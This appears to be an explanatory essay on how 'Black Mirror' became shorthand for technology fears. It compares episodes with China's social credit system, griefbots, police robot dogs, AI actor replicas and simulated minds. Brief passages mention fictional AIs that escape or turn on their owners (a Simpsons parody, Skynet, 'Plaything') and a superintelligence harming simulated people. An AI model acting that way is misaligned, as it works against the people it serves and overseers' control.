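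*The Simpsons* had done this before. *7 Years Later, The Simpsons is Doing Another Parody*, on the entertainment site ComicBook.com, describes an earlier segment in which an AI copy of Marge, the mother, tries to escape from housework. The segment was based on the "cookie" in "White Christmas", *Black Mirror*'s word for a conscious digital copy of a person, and Brooker made a cameo appearance. According to the same article, the early Halloween specials borrowed many of their plots from *The Twilight Zone*, so *Black Mirror* now supplies material as that series once did. Two of these three stories feature an AI that works against the people around it, a much larger share than in the original series. Three stories are too few to prove much, but these comedy writers evidently saw a disobedient AI as suitable material for a *Black Mirror* joke.

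### Orwell, Kafka and Skynet

English already had several names for fears that came from fiction. Each of them calls up a different culprit.

| Shorthand | Origin | What people use it for | Usual culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Orwellian" | George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) | Mass surveillance, propaganda, falsified language and history | A state |
| "Kafkaesque" | Franz Kafka's fiction, such as *The Trial* (1925) | Being trapped by rules that nobody will explain | Officials out of reach |
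| "Twilight Zone" | The American series (1959–1964) | Events so strange that reality itself seems altered | Often nobody |
| "Terminator" or "Skynet" | The film *The Terminator* (1984) | A powerful AI that turns on humanity | A machine |
| "Black Mirror" | The British series (2011 onwards) | Appealing everyday technology that turns out badly | Companies, other users, oneself |

"Black Mirror" differs from "Orwellian" most clearly on consent. In Orwell's novel, the state installs a screen that watches people in their homes, and they can't refuse it. In "The Entire History of You", people have the recorder put behind their ear because they like it. Brooker made a similar distinction when ShortList asked him about China's plans for a social credit system, which people kept comparing to "Nosedive". He thought the plan more sinister than his episode because a central government would do the assessing.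 Under the division in the table, such a scheme is at least as Orwellian as it is "Black Mirror".

"Kafkaesque" partly describes "Common People", where the terms keep changing and the couple can't appeal to anyone with the power to help. But Kafka's characters seldom get anything they want from the system that traps them, while Amanda gets her life back for a while.

According to Ribbonfarm, *The Twilight Zone* explores what would happen if the world were different, for instance if the Earth were spiralling into the Sun, while *Black Mirror* explores human nature, for instance whether all our relationships rest on lies. This is unfair to Rod Serling, who often used strange worlds to write about prejudice. But it fits how people use the titles as catchphrases, since they say "Twilight Zone" when they can't explain something and "Black Mirror" when they can explain it all too well.

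Before 2011, there was no popular shorthand for harm from a product that people chose and enjoy, supplied by a company that wants their money or attention. Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) came close by imagining people whom pleasure keeps docile, but a world government runs that system, and "Huxleyan" never became everyday English. People could call a technology "creepy" or "dystopian", but those words don't identify a cause.

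*Terminator* was already a shorthand for misaligned superintelligence, since its Skynet is a military computer system that decides to exterminate humanity. Dzieza's 2014 essay associated *Terminator* with "ominously powerful AI" and *Black Mirror* with "contemporary internet-age creepiness". The *Terminator* shorthand has a drawback, because it brings to mind metal skeletons with guns, while a superintelligence might do its damage entirely through computers and the people who obey it. But people who picked up the newer phrase could still use the older one, so if *Black Mirror* drew concern away from superintelligence, it did not do so by leaving people without a word for it.

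### How often do people say it?

In 2017 ShortList searched Twitter for "like an episode of Black Mirror" and roughly estimated from the results that somebody made the comparison about once every three hours. That is eight times a day, on a site where users posted hundreds of millions of messages a day. The article doesn't say what period it covered or whether it excluded posts about the programme itself. The search would also have missed "so Black Mirror", "a bit Black Mirror" and posts in other languages. In 2020 Quartz wrote that a quick Twitter search for the title would bring up thousands of comparisons, but it gave no rate, so it is unclear from the two articles whether the phrase became more common.

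The website Meme.com published an entry in August 2026 that defines *Black Mirror* as online shorthand for any real news story that feels as dystopian as the show's plots. The entry is evidence that this usage exists, but not of how common it is. Academic work about the series is easier to count. Bubniak and Camargo (2025), in *Narrativas do Imaginário Tecnológico*, reviewed 27 theses and dissertations about it in a Brazilian database. That count shows how much graduate students in Brazil write about the series, but not how often other people mention it when they see a new gadget.

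A better count would use a fixed set of newspapers from 2010 to 2026 and divide each month's total by the number of articles published that month, since archives grow. The search terms should be comparisons such as "like something out of Black Mirror" and "very Black Mirror", because a search for the title alone would mostly find television coverage. The results would still need checking, because television coverage can use these comparisons too. Schroeder's article, which is about the third series of *Black Mirror*, has the line "It's like an episode of 'Black Mirror'" under its headline.

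Deleting every article that mentions Netflix or Brooker would remove remarks about the programme, but also many figurative uses, since reporters often explain the comparison by adding "the Netflix drama". A safer method would be for two people to read a random sample separately, mark each mention as figurative or about the programme, and report how often they agreed. The share of figurative mentions in the sample could then be used to estimate their number in the full set. Articles from before the programme began in December 2011 would provide a check, because any match in them must refer to something else, such as Arcade Fire's 2007 song "Black Mirror".

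Search-engine data would be less useful, because most people who type the title into Google presumably want to watch the series or read about it. Searches would jump with each release, and again in August 2026 for "Yellow Mirror". Legislative records are more promising. Politicians seldom discuss television shows in debates, so a much larger share of the mentions in Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, or in the American Congressional Record should be figurative. The speaker's name and the bill under discussion would also show which technologies lawmakers had in mind.

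Researchers could run the same searches for "Orwellian" and "Skynet", but they would have to interpret any difference in frequency carefully. People come across intrusive apps and fake videos every week, and each one is an occasion to say "Black Mirror", but they don't come across a rogue superintelligence. "Black Mirror" could therefore be far more common than "Skynet" even among people who fear a superintelligence more.

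## How well do the famous comparisons fit the facts?

People often liken China's social credit system to "Nosedive", chatbots that imitate the dead to "Be Right Back", police robots to "Metalhead", and AI copies of actors to "Joan Is Awful". The comparison with China is the least accurate of the four, yet the misconception behind it helped shape a European law. "Be Right Back" comes closest to a real product, but nobody yet knows whether such products affect mourners as the episode suggests.

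### "Nosedive" and China's social credit system

In "Nosedive", a low average rating keeps Lacie off a plane. Chinese courts also stop people from flying. By the end of 2018 they had blocked over 17 million plane journeys and 5 million high-speed rail journeys, according to Fortune (2019), which called this "a bit too close" to the episode. Those figures count journeys, so the same person may be counted many times.

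These travellers were on a list of people and companies that could obey a court order, usually to repay a debt or pay a fine, but refuse to. The Supreme People's Court began the list in 2013. Until they comply, those on it can't fly, take high-speed trains, stay in expensive hotels or send their children to costly private schools. About nine million people were on the list in 2024, according to The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?* A debtor gets onto the list through a single court case and can get off it by paying. None of the travellers had a rating like Lacie's, which falls because many strangers each dislike her a little.

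The word "social" adds to the confusion. Shanghai Municipality's (2024) regulations define social credit as how well people and organisations meet their legal and contractual obligations in social and economic life, which leaves out manners and popularity. The China Story explains that planners first called the scheme a "national" credit system, then changed the word to "social" in 2002 to stress that society, rather than the government, would build it. They wanted it to deal with counterfeit goods, fraud and chains of unpaid debts between companies. Besides the courts' list, regulators keep blacklists for serious offences such as dumping pollutants in rivers or making substandard medicine.

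China has no single score for every citizen. *China's social credit score*, a 2022 briefing from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes the country's social credit system as fragmented, barely digitised and mostly about businesses. Businesses do get scores, and *Comprehensive Score* (Zumholz, 2025) describes a national standard, in force since June 2025, for rating how well a company complies with regulations. The rating draws on the company's penalties, tax and environmental records, and any blacklists it is on.

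The mistaken picture has some basis in fact. In the early 2010s, some local governments in China began giving residents points and deducting them for quarrelling with neighbours or setting off fireworks at the wrong time. Volunteers did the scoring, not AI. The best-known scheme, in Rongcheng, a small place in Shandong province, was compulsory. During the pandemic, some cities blacklisted people who refused to wear a mask.

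In 2015 a subsidiary of the shopping company Alibaba launched Sesame Credit, which gave users a three-digit score based partly on what they bought. An executive suggested that somebody who buys beer might be less trustworthy than somebody who buys nappies. The scores of a user's friends made up 5 per cent of the user's own score. China's central bank refused Sesame Credit a credit licence in 2017 because Alibaba would have been assessing the same customers it lent and sold to. Sesame Credit still exists, but it is voluntary and does little.

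Nobody in China ever combined the courts' travel bans, Rongcheng's points and Sesame Credit's interest in a user's friends, though together they would be very like "Nosedive". The New Statesman, a British magazine, pointed out that a poor Sesame score could not put anyone on the blacklist. CHRGJ (2021), a human rights centre at New York University, complained that people often confuse the company schemes with the government's programme, and that the image of one score for every action, "much like a Black Mirror episode", had become entrenched in the West. Local Chinese officials were confused too, and when researchers asked them in 2019 what the system was, they asked the researchers the same question.

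Chinese lawyers objected to the local experiments too, arguing that eating on the subway has nothing to do with credit. In 2019 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's main economic planning body, ordered that local schemes could use points to reward people but not to penalise them. At the end of 2020 the central government told local authorities to reserve blacklists for serious offences, and most of the experiments ended over the next few years. Rongcheng made its scheme voluntary, and German journalists who visited in 2024 found that nobody cared about collecting points any more. Even in Hangzhou, a large city with one of the more popular schemes, only about 15 per cent of residents had signed up.

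China's State Council announced the current policy in March 2025, with 23 measures meant to help build a unified national market. *中共中央办公厅国务院办公厅关于健全社会信用体系的意见* (2025) ("Opinions on Improving the Social Credit System") still allows local governments to evaluate individuals, but only as a guide to giving rewards. It forbids them to use private information or anything unrelated to credit, and it requires a legal basis for every penalty. People and companies on the lists of serious offenders can lose access to government money, tax breaks and civil service jobs, and the policy adds new lists for the property market, the internet, recruitment and long-term energy contracts. The government is retreating from scoring people while extending blacklisting to more parts of the economy.

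China's planning commission published a draft social credit law in November 2022, but the country had not enacted it by 17 January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*. New rules on "credit repair" took effect on 1 April 2026, as CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China* had announced. Credit repair lets offenders who put things right get off the public lists and escape the penalties. But according to 人民网's *信用修复没有方便之门* (2026) ("There Is No Easy Way to Repair Credit"), a column on the website of the Communist Party's main newspaper, repair never deletes the facts from the record and only changes their status from "not repaired" to "repaired".

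The comparison is most wrong about who does the judging. In "Nosedive" everybody Lacie meets rates her and the government hardly appears, whereas in China courts and regulators do the judging, as a shopping company did for a time. Brooker thought a government scheme more sinister than his own. The comparison is right that trouble in one part of life can spread to others. Chinese courts have blacklisted companies that failed to pay a fine of just 500 yuan (about $70) and then banned their executives from flying. In *Untrustworthy*, the legal scholar Daum, who thinks outsiders have misread the system, still worries about what the government might do with new technology, because China has no independent courts or free press to restrain it. People looking for a universal score may miss both problems.

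The mistaken picture also affected European law. The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans "social scoring", and Genicot shows in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era* that the ban's sponsors had China in mind. Thierry Breton, then a European commissioner, said in 2023 that China used social scoring "to control individuals" and that Europe would ban it. The ban covers AI systems that rate people over time on their social behaviour or personal traits, if the rating leads to bad treatment that is in an unrelated part of life or out of proportion to what they did. An airline that refused Lacie a seat because strangers had found her rude would probably break this law if an AI system had produced her rating. A bank may still score borrowers on relevant financial data, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

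Nobody has shown that European lawmakers would have written the ban differently without "Nosedive". They could have got their idea of China from newspapers, some of which used the episode to explain the Chinese system. The law can still be useful even though they misunderstood China. The first draft covered only public authorities, but the final version also covers companies, and Genicot argues that it could protect Europeans from unfair scoring at home. China was willing to join a UNESCO recommendation in 2021 that AI should not be used for social scoring, presumably because it didn't think the description applied to its own system.

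### "Be Right Back" and chatbots of the dead

"Be Right Back" begins with a young couple, Martha and Ash, moving into his family's remote house. The next day Ash dies while returning the hired van. At the funeral a friend tells Martha about a service that imitates dead people, and signs her up even though Martha shouts at her. After learning she is pregnant, Martha tries the service. The software has learned from Ash's messages and social media posts, and at first it only exchanges texts with her. She then uploads videos so that it can speak in his voice, and she starts ignoring her sister's calls. When she drops her phone and briefly loses contact with the software, she panics.

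The service then offers her a synthetic body, which she activates at home. The android looks like Ash but never sleeps or argues. Martha takes it to a cliff and orders it to jump. When she complains that the real Ash would have refused, it begs for its life. Years later she keeps it in the attic and lets her daughter visit it at weekends.

Brooker got the idea partly from his discomfort at deleting a dead acquaintance's number from his phone. He had also read about ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s whose creator found his secretary having a very personal conversation with it. Up late at night with a new baby, he wondered what it would be like if the people he was reading on Twitter were dead and software was imitating them.

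Eugenia Kuyda's griefbot appeared three years after "Be Right Back." Her friend Roman Mazurenko died in Moscow in November 2015 after a car hit him. Kuyda already ran a chatbot company, Luka, so she had engineers who could train a program on thousands of his text messages. She reportedly watched the episode after his death and before building the bot. She had doubts, and asked whether such a program helps a person let go or is "just having a dead person in your attic."

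Luka released the bot to the public in May 2016. Most of the response was positive, but four of Kuyda's friends found the bot disturbing. Like the first version of Ash, it answered in text and drew on what a dead man had written, but it was open to anyone, so it served as a kind of public memorial. Kuyda noticed that many people wrote to it mainly to tell Mazurenko something.

Kuyda's experiment helped inspire her next product, Replika, which opened to the public in 2017 and by her count had more than 30 million sign-ups by 2024. Users create a new companion, not a griefbot modeled on someone who has died, and many treat it as a friend or partner. Replika therefore mostly serves people who want company, and little in "Be Right Back" applies to them.

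Replika's users also learned what it is like when a company changes a companion they love. In February 2023 Luka stopped the companions from having sexual conversations, shortly after Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop using Italians' data. Many users wrote that their partner had become a stranger, and some described the change as a bereavement. The authority fined Luka 5 million euros in 2025. Brooker nearly put a similar danger into "Be Right Back". He recalls a scene, possibly even filmed, in which Martha runs out of credit and has to top it up. The finished episode omits it, and the cost of the service hardly affects the story.

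By 2025 a bereaved person had several services to choose from. Project December sold typed conversations with a simulated person for about $10. HereAfter AI interviewed people while they were alive and later played their recorded stories in answer to their relatives' questions. Its customers choose what to leave behind, an important difference from "Be Right Back", in which Ash never agreed to become a chatbot. In November 2025 the American start-up 2wai advertised an app with a film in which a pregnant woman talks to an avatar of her dead mother, and the avatar keeps talking to the grandson until he is an adult. Many viewers compared the advertisement to "Be Right Back", although the mother in it had recorded herself for the purpose.

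There is little evidence on whether griefbots help or harm. In *The "Conversation" about Loss* (2023), Anna Xygkou and colleagues interviewed ten mourners who had used chatbots. Most valued the experience, often because they could say things they had left unsaid. The interviews gave little support to the fear that users would withdraw from living people. But these ten people had chosen to use a chatbot and agreed to discuss it, so their experiences can't show what would happen to mourners in general.

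In *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (2024), Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska of the University of Cambridge imagined three products, including one that starts advertising food deliveries in a dead grandmother's voice. They recommended safeguards such as age limits and a dignified way to shut a bot down. Their scenarios are useful warnings, but they are fiction too, and don't measure how often such harm occurs.

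"Be Right Back" suggests that an imitation can keep a mourner from moving on. To test this, researchers would have to offer a griefbot to a random half of a large group of bereaved people, follow everyone for a year or more, and compare how many in each half developed prolonged grief disorder, a lasting and disabling form of grief. Many psychologists think that a continuing bond with a dead person, through photographs or imagined conversations, is a normal part of grieving. A griefbot might be another way to keep such a bond, or it might differ because it replies.

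### "Metalhead" and robots with four legs

Police robots look like the killer in "Metalhead" because both draw on earlier robots from the American company Boston Dynamics. The company built BigDog, a four-legged robot for carrying soldiers' loads, in 2005 with military funding. Brooker has said that videos of the company's robots inspired the episode, which came out in December 2017. Boston Dynamics put a smaller model, Spot, on general sale in 2020.

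The New York Police Department leased a Spot robot and used it in early 2021 at a home invasion in the Bronx and in a public housing building in Manhattan. Residents and politicians objected to the surveillance and the expense, and many people compared it to the robots in "Metalhead". The department ended the $94,000 lease early, in April 2021. The comparison may have contributed, but so did the arguments over police budgets that followed the murder of George Floyd in 2020. In 2023, however, New York announced that it was buying two of the robots.

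Police mostly use robot dogs to look into places where a person might get shot, whereas the one in "Metalhead" hunts a person through a house. In March 2024, Massachusetts state troopers sent a Spot robot into a house in Barnstable where a gunman had barricaded himself. The man shot the robot, which took bullets that might have hit a trooper.

The word "autonomous" is confusing in these discussions because a robot can do some things by itself and not others. Spot's operator steers it with a tablet while the robot works out where to put its feet. It can also walk a recorded patrol route without anybody steering. The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The dog in "Metalhead" meets that definition, but Spot does not because it has no weapon and selects no targets.

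Armies have put guns on robot dogs. In October 2021 the American company Ghost Robotics displayed one with a rifle on its back, and its chief executive said that a person would control the weapon remotely. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers using a rifle-carrying robot dog during an exercise in Cambodia. Both machines look like the one in the finished episode, but they work more like the one in Brooker's discarded first script, which a man operates from home. Other weapons fall between remote control and full autonomy. Their software finds and follows a target, and a soldier decides whether to fire. How much control the soldier has depends on how much time and information he has to decide.

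The comparison also emphasizes the legs, which don't make a weapon autonomous. In the war in Ukraine, small flying drones can steer themselves through the last part of an attack once an operator has picked the target, so jamming the radio link no longer protects the target. In that respect, these drones are closer to the episode's dog than anything the New York police own.

A police robot had killed someone before "Metalhead" appeared. In July 2016, officers in Dallas attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to a gunman who had killed five of their colleagues, and detonated the explosives. The machine had no legs or autonomy. When San Francisco's supervisors voted in November 2022 to let the police use robots to kill in extreme cases, they were considering the same kind of remote-controlled machine. They reversed the decision a week later after protests. A ban on autonomous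 weapons would not have affected either city, because an officer chose the target in Dallas and would have done so in San Francisco.

### "Joan Is Awful" and AI copies of actors

Joan Tait, a manager at a technology company, turns on Streamberry, a streaming service that closely resembles Netflix, and finds a new drama called *Joan Is Awful*. In it, the actor Salma Hayek re-enacts Joan's day, including when she fired an employee and kissed a former boyfriend. Joan's fiancé leaves her and she loses her job. Her lawyer tells her she can't sue because she agreed to everything when she accepted Streamberry's terms and conditions. Hayek has only licensed her image, and a powerful computer generates each episode from what Joan's phone picks up.

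Joan does something so disgusting in a church that Hayek, whose likeness must repeat it on screen, wants to get out of the deal. Hayek's lawyer says the contract covers this too. The two women break into Streamberry, where they learn that the company plans a personal drama for every subscriber, and that the dramas are cruel because viewers watch more when the content is negative. They also discover that they are characters in a drama about the real Joan, which raises a question about digital minds, but Joan destroys the computer anyway.

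Netflix released "Joan Is Awful" on 15 June 2023. On 14 July the American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, went on strike against the big studios and streaming companies, including Netflix. The day before, its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, had said that the companies wanted to scan background actors, pay them for one day and then use the scans forever without further consent or payment. The companies called this false and said their proposal allowed them to use a scan only in the production that had hired the actor, and that any other use would need new consent. Actors and reporters used the episode to explain what was at stake, and its timing made it look well informed.

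AI was already on SAG-AFTRA's agenda before "Joan Is Awful" came out. The union had publicly demanded a say over digital copies of its members months earlier, and its members had authorised a strike ten days before the episode's release. The episode gave the actors a story that people outside the industry already knew.

The strike ended on 9 November 2023. Under the contract that followed, a company needed an actor's clear consent to make a digital replica and had to give a reasonably specific description of the intended use. If the company made the replica with the actor's help, it had to pay for the days the actor would otherwise have worked. If it built the replica from old footage, it had to negotiate a fee. The contract also stopped companies from using replicas of background actors to avoid hiring the required number of real ones. Companies could still create wholly synthetic performers,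 but had to notify the union and bargain with it.

Several states passed laws too. Tennessee extended its protection of people's likenesses to their voices in 2024. California passed a law the same year that cancels a contract clause on digital replicas if the replica does work the performer would otherwise have done in person, the clause doesn't describe the uses reasonably specifically, and the performer negotiated without a lawyer or a union. This law best protects unknown performers who sign whatever they are offered. It might not help Hayek's character if her lawyer negotiated the licence.

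The episode is right that a vague permission, given once, can cover uses nobody had imagined. It is less useful for understanding the background actors, who were the most exposed in 2023. A famous actor can refuse a bad deal and find other work, while an extra who refuses a scan may lose the day's job. Joan isn't a performer, so the union contract wouldn't protect her. She would have to argue that a clause buried in a streaming service's terms is unfair or invades her privacy, and in many countries she would have a good chance of winning.

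It also leaves out the possibility of replacing actors without copying any particular one. In September 2025 a Dutch producer, Eline Van der Velden, presented Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress". SAG-AFTRA objected that such characters rely on the work of countless real performers, whose recordings trained the software. Consent is much harder to arrange in that case because no single person can complain that the face is theirs.

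### What "it predicted this" can mean

When people say that *Black Mirror* predicted something, they may mean that Brooker described it before it existed. Often they mean only that he saw where an existing product was heading, or that the news reminds them of an episode. Checking what already existed when each episode came out helps to tell these meanings apart.

| Episode | Already in existence | What the episode added | Closest match since |
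|---|---|---|---|
| "Be Right Back" (2013) | Chatbots, and a talking robot head modelled on a living woman | A service that imitates a dead person from his messages | Kuyda's bot and later services, without the android |
| "Nosedive" (2016) | Ratings for drivers and sellers, Sesame Credit, Chinese local points | One public rating for everybody | None on a national scale |
| "Metalhead" (2017) | BigDog, and a killing by a remote-controlled police robot | A walking robot that hunts people by itself | Armed walking robots under remote control |
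| "Joan Is Awful" (2023) | Digital doubles of actors, and union demands about them | An automatic daily drama about a subscriber | AI copies of performers, made under contract |

On this evidence, "Be Right Back" has the best claim to foresight. It described software that learns from a dead person's messages, and a mourner who is unsure whether to use it, before Kuyda built anything. What came true in the other three mostly existed already, and most of what Brooker added hasn't happened.

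Even one good match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the series has had so many chances. Suppose that each of its 34 stories contains ten details that could come true, and that each detail has a 1 per cent chance every year of resembling something in the news by luck. We should then expect three or four of the 340 details to match after one year, and about 33 after ten years. A journalist could write that *Black Mirror* had predicted the future roughly every four months, although nobody had any foresight. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning holds for any similar ones. If some details tend to come true together, the matches arrive in clusters, but the average stays the same.

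Lists of the series' predictions leave out the failures. Nobody sells an implant that records everything its owner sees, as in "The Entire History of You", and robot bees have not taken over pollination. Critics also decide after the event what counts as a match, so they can make "Be Right Back" a hit or a miss by choosing whether to count its android.

A fair test would first list every invented device in the series, what would count as a match for each, and the date by which it should appear. People who had not seen the news coverage would then judge which devices had been matched. Their results would need to be compared with something, such as other science fiction from the same years or what technology reporters expected at the time, because anyone who follows the industry will get some things right.

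The dates would be the hardest part to check. Most episodes take place in an unspecified near future, so nobody can say that Brooker was wrong about a device that hasn't appeared yet. "Plaything" is one of the few exceptions. It opens in 2034 and shows a colony of digital creatures taking over the government's central computer, so anyone can check at the end of that year whether this has happened.

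## What does it say about suffering in digital minds?

Nobody has yet copied a person's mind into a computer, so the cookie has no real counterpart, unlike the chatbot in "Be Right Back". *Black Mirror* returns to the idea repeatedly, showing digital minds that can be lonely, bored or in agony for as long as whoever controls the computer chooses. Viewers see a human actor play the copy, which makes it easy to accept that a copy would suffer, but it is much harder to establish whether it really would.

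### How a cookie is made and broken

"White Christmas" (2014) begins with two men, Matt and Joe, who have shared a snowbound cabin for five years and hardly spoken. On Christmas Day Matt gets Joe talking by describing his own past. He used to coach shy men in seduction, watching through implants in their eyes, until a woman poisoned one of his clients. When Matt's wife found out, she "blocked" him, so they could see each other only as blurred shapes.

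That was a hobby, and Matt's paid job was preparing cookies for a company called Smartelligence. A rich client named Greta rejects a hospital breakfast because the toast is slightly too brown. She wants a house that runs exactly to her taste, and the company reasons that nobody knows her taste better than she does. She has an operation at a clinic, and by the end a bean-sized chip holds a working copy of her mind.

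The copy thinks she is Greta. She remembers everything up to counting backwards from ten as the anaesthetic took hold. As far as she can tell, she lay down on an operating table and woke up without a body. People rely on memory to know who they are when they wake up, so the copy has the same grounds for her belief as the original has. *The Cookie*, from Sci-fi interfaces, a blog about the design of imaginary machines, lists Matt's three tasks as telling the copy what she is, teaching her the job, and breaking her will.

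Matt gives her a simulated body in a white room with only a control panel. She refuses to work. He turns a dial, and three weeks pass for her in seconds, with nothing to do and no way to sleep. She still refuses, so he makes six months pass the same way. When he speaks to her again, she is desperate for something to do. The next morning she opens Greta's shutters, warms the floor and makes the toast.

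Sci-fi interfaces' *Mind Crimes* (2017) argues that none of this cruelty is necessary. Ordinary software could store Greta's preferences, and a company able to remove a mind's need for sleep could presumably remove its boredom too. But Matt uses boredom to make her obey. She can speak only to someone wearing a paired headset, so after he leaves she can't complain to anyone. If he pushes a copy too far and it goes mad, the company sells it to the games industry as cannon fodder. Brooker first imagined the story as a comedy in which a mind inside a toaster falls in love with its owner, then realised how horrible that would be for the mind.

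Joe is disgusted, and eventually explains how he came to the cabin. His girlfriend, Beth, blocked him after a quarrel about her pregnancy and then left. Every Christmas he went to her father's house to watch a child he believed was his daughter, though the block hid the girl's face too. When Beth died in a train crash, the block ended, and he saw that another man was the father. He killed Beth's father with a snow globe and fled. The girl went out into the snow for help and froze to death.

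Once Joe confesses, Matt disappears. This Joe is also a cookie. The real Joe had refused to talk, so the police copied him and sent Matt into the simulation to win the copy's trust. According to Black Mirror Wiki's *White Christmas*, the operation lasted five years for the copy and 70 minutes for the police. Matt had agreed to do it to avoid prison. He is freed, but the authorities register him as a sex offender and block him from everyone in the world. An officer then speeds up the copy's clock, sets the Christmas song that was playing during the murder to repeat, and goes home for the holiday.

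### A thousand years a minute

The officer chooses a rate of 1,000 years a minute, or 1.44 million years a day, and doesn't plan to switch the cookie off until after Christmas. In the first five hours, the copy would live through 300,000 years, about the age of our species. If the song lasts five minutes, the copy would hear it roughly 150 billion times a day.

The officer probably thinks of this as a prank. It takes him a few seconds and has no consequences for him, yet a day of it lasts 18,000 eighty-year lifetimes for the cookie. At this rate, even carelessness can do great harm. If he switches it off one second late, he adds almost seventeen years. The usual limits on cruelty don't apply to the cookie. People usually have some sense of how much harm they are doing because the victim's time passes at the same speed as their own, and a torturer has to stay in the room or at least pay a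 guard.

However, the sum counts every year of torment equally. A mind with a human memory could not remember a million years, and it might break down in the first few minutes. It is unclear who would be suffering after that, or how much. Matt worries about breaking copies completely.

The rate is also physically far-fetched, because it would mean running a mind about 526 million times faster than a brain. Nerve cells signal on a scale of about a thousandth of a second, so the device would have to work through each thousandth of a second of brain activity in about two trillionths of a second. Light travels only about half a millimetre in that time, and a single clock cycle on a fast processor today takes about a hundred times as long. The interrogation is far less outlandish, because fitting five years into 70 minutes needs a speed-up of about 38,000 times.

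Somebody with enough computers could also reach the same total without any speed-up, by running 1.44 million copies for one year each. Copying a program costs almost nothing, which is why some researchers take the episode seriously. Max Daniel, then at the Foundational Research Institute, a group working to reduce future suffering, opened his talk *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them* with the story of Greta's copy. The written version, *S-risks* (2017), defines an s-risk as the risk of an event that causes suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", meaning large compared with all expected future suffering.

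One tormented assistant falls far short of that definition. Greta's copy is a useful example for Daniel because his audience was new to the subject, and "astronomical suffering" is too abstract to stir much feeling. Nobody in charge in the story is motivated by sadism. Smartelligence wants to sell a convenience, and its customers want their toast made the way they like it. If digital minds can suffer and are profitable to own, ordinary commerce could produce a great many of them.

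Sci-fi interfaces connects the same scenes to "mind crime", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for harming conscious beings inside a computer. One of his worries is that a superintelligence could do this without meaning to hurt anyone. If people asked it how to avoid the worst catastrophes, it might look for an answer by simulating the whole world in such detail that the simulated people are conscious, putting them through plagues and wars, and deleting them before starting the next run. Concerns about digital minds and superintelligence overlap here, although "White Christmas" itself has no superintelligence in it.

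### A resort, a spaceship and a museum

"San Junipero" (2016) shows people choosing to become digital minds. Yorkie meets Kelly in a seaside nightclub in 1987, and they fall in love. The town turns out to be a simulation that old people can visit for a few hours a week and where the dead can live permanently. Outside the simulation, Yorkie has been paralysed since a car crash at 21, after her parents reacted badly to learning that she was gay. She wants to die so that she can live in San Junipero permanently. Kelly marries her to be able to authorise her death against the family's wishes.

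Kelly, who is also dying, at first refuses to follow. Her daughter died before the town existed, and her husband chose not to go there without their daughter. Kelly eventually changes her mind, and the last scenes cut between the couple dancing and a hall of computer servers. Brooker has said they have the happiest ending imaginable.

The ending of "San Junipero" is happy only if the programs on the servers feel something and really are Yorkie and Kelly. If the programs feel nothing, both women have died and nobody is experiencing the simulated life. If they are conscious but only copies, two new people are enjoying that life with the dead women's memories. Consciousness matters just as much in "White Christmas", where the officer's prank would be harmless if the cookie were unconscious. Whether the cookie is the original person matters much less, because a conscious copy would suffer under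 torture either way.

In "USS Callister" (2017), the programmer Robert Daly imprisons digital copies of colleagues who look down on him in a private version of the online game he created. He plays the captain of a starship modelled on his favourite television show and makes the copies play his adoring crew. When the copy of Nanette Cole, a new employee, disobeys, he removes her face so that she can't breathe. He has already copied another crew member's young son and killed that copy in front of the father. The crew blackmail the real Nanette into stealing the DNA samples Daly could use to remake them, then escape through an update to the game, leaving him trapped inside it.

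Daly makes his copies from DNA on things like a coffee cup, and they have the originals' memories. But DNA doesn't contain memories, so at most he should get something like an identical twin. Brooker's first draft accounted for the memories with a recording implant, which he cut because it took too long to explain. Instead, a character calls the machine a gizmo.

The sequel, "USS Callister: Into Infinity" (2025), looks more closely at what copying involves. The company's chief executive, James Walton, has put a copy of Daly alone at the centre of the game to build new planets forever. The digital Nanette finds him and asks for help. The real Nanette is in a coma, and Daly's copy offers to move the digital Nanette into her body. When he begins a "copy and paste", she realises that this would leave a second Nanette with him and demands "cut and paste" instead. He attacks her, she kills him,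 and she wakes in the hospital with the rest of the crew living inside her head. On a computer, cutting and pasting normally means making a copy and deleting the original, so it is debatable whether she has moved or has died and left a successor.

"Black Museum" (2017) has the cruellest uses of the idea. Rolo Haynes, who once recruited people for medical experiments, shows a visitor, Nish, around his collection of crime exhibits. One exhibit is a toy monkey that holds the mind of a woman named Carrie. While she was in a coma, Rolo had her mind transferred into part of her husband's brain so that she could see and feel through him. Her husband tired of having her there and began pausing her, once for months. After he met someone else, Rolo moved Carrie into the monkey, where she can communicate only by playing the phrases "Monkey loves you" and "Monkey needs a hug". The authorities later outlawed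 the technology because it let people express too few emotions, but Carrie is still in the monkey when Nish visits.

Rolo's main attraction is Clayton Leigh, who signed over his digital self while on death row. Visitors pull a lever to electrocute his conscious hologram, and each takes home a souvenir containing a copy of him being shocked. Clayton's daughter, Nish, poisons Rolo, transfers his mind into her father's hologram and electrocutes both, which ends her father's ordeal. Then she drives away with a souvenir of Rolo in permanent agony hanging from her mirror. Some critics read this as a happy ending. A viewer who cheers accepts endless torture for a bad enough person, much as the officer did with Joe.

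By 2023 Brooker was wary of repeating himself. He told the film magazine Empire that he had written many episodes in which somebody discovers that they were inside a computer all along, and that this was one reason he loosened the format that year. A GamesRadar+ article about the sixth series was titled *Charlie Brooker doesn't want Black Mirror to be known as the 'tech is bad' show anymore*. That series had only one story about simulated people, "Joan Is Awful". The seventh returned to them with the *Callister* sequel and "Hotel Reverie".

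### Would a copy feel anything?

These episodes present a copy as conscious by showing the white room from inside, without arguing for the claim. Matt, standing in Greta's kitchen, sees a plastic egg with a blue light, and when he tells himself that it is only code, nothing he can observe proves him wrong. In *Consciousness technology in Black Mirror. Do cookies feel pain?*, Gamez and Johnson (2020) take up the question that Brooker skips, using the cookies, the residents of San Junipero, Daly's crew and Clayton to ask whether such things would feel pain and how anybody could tell.

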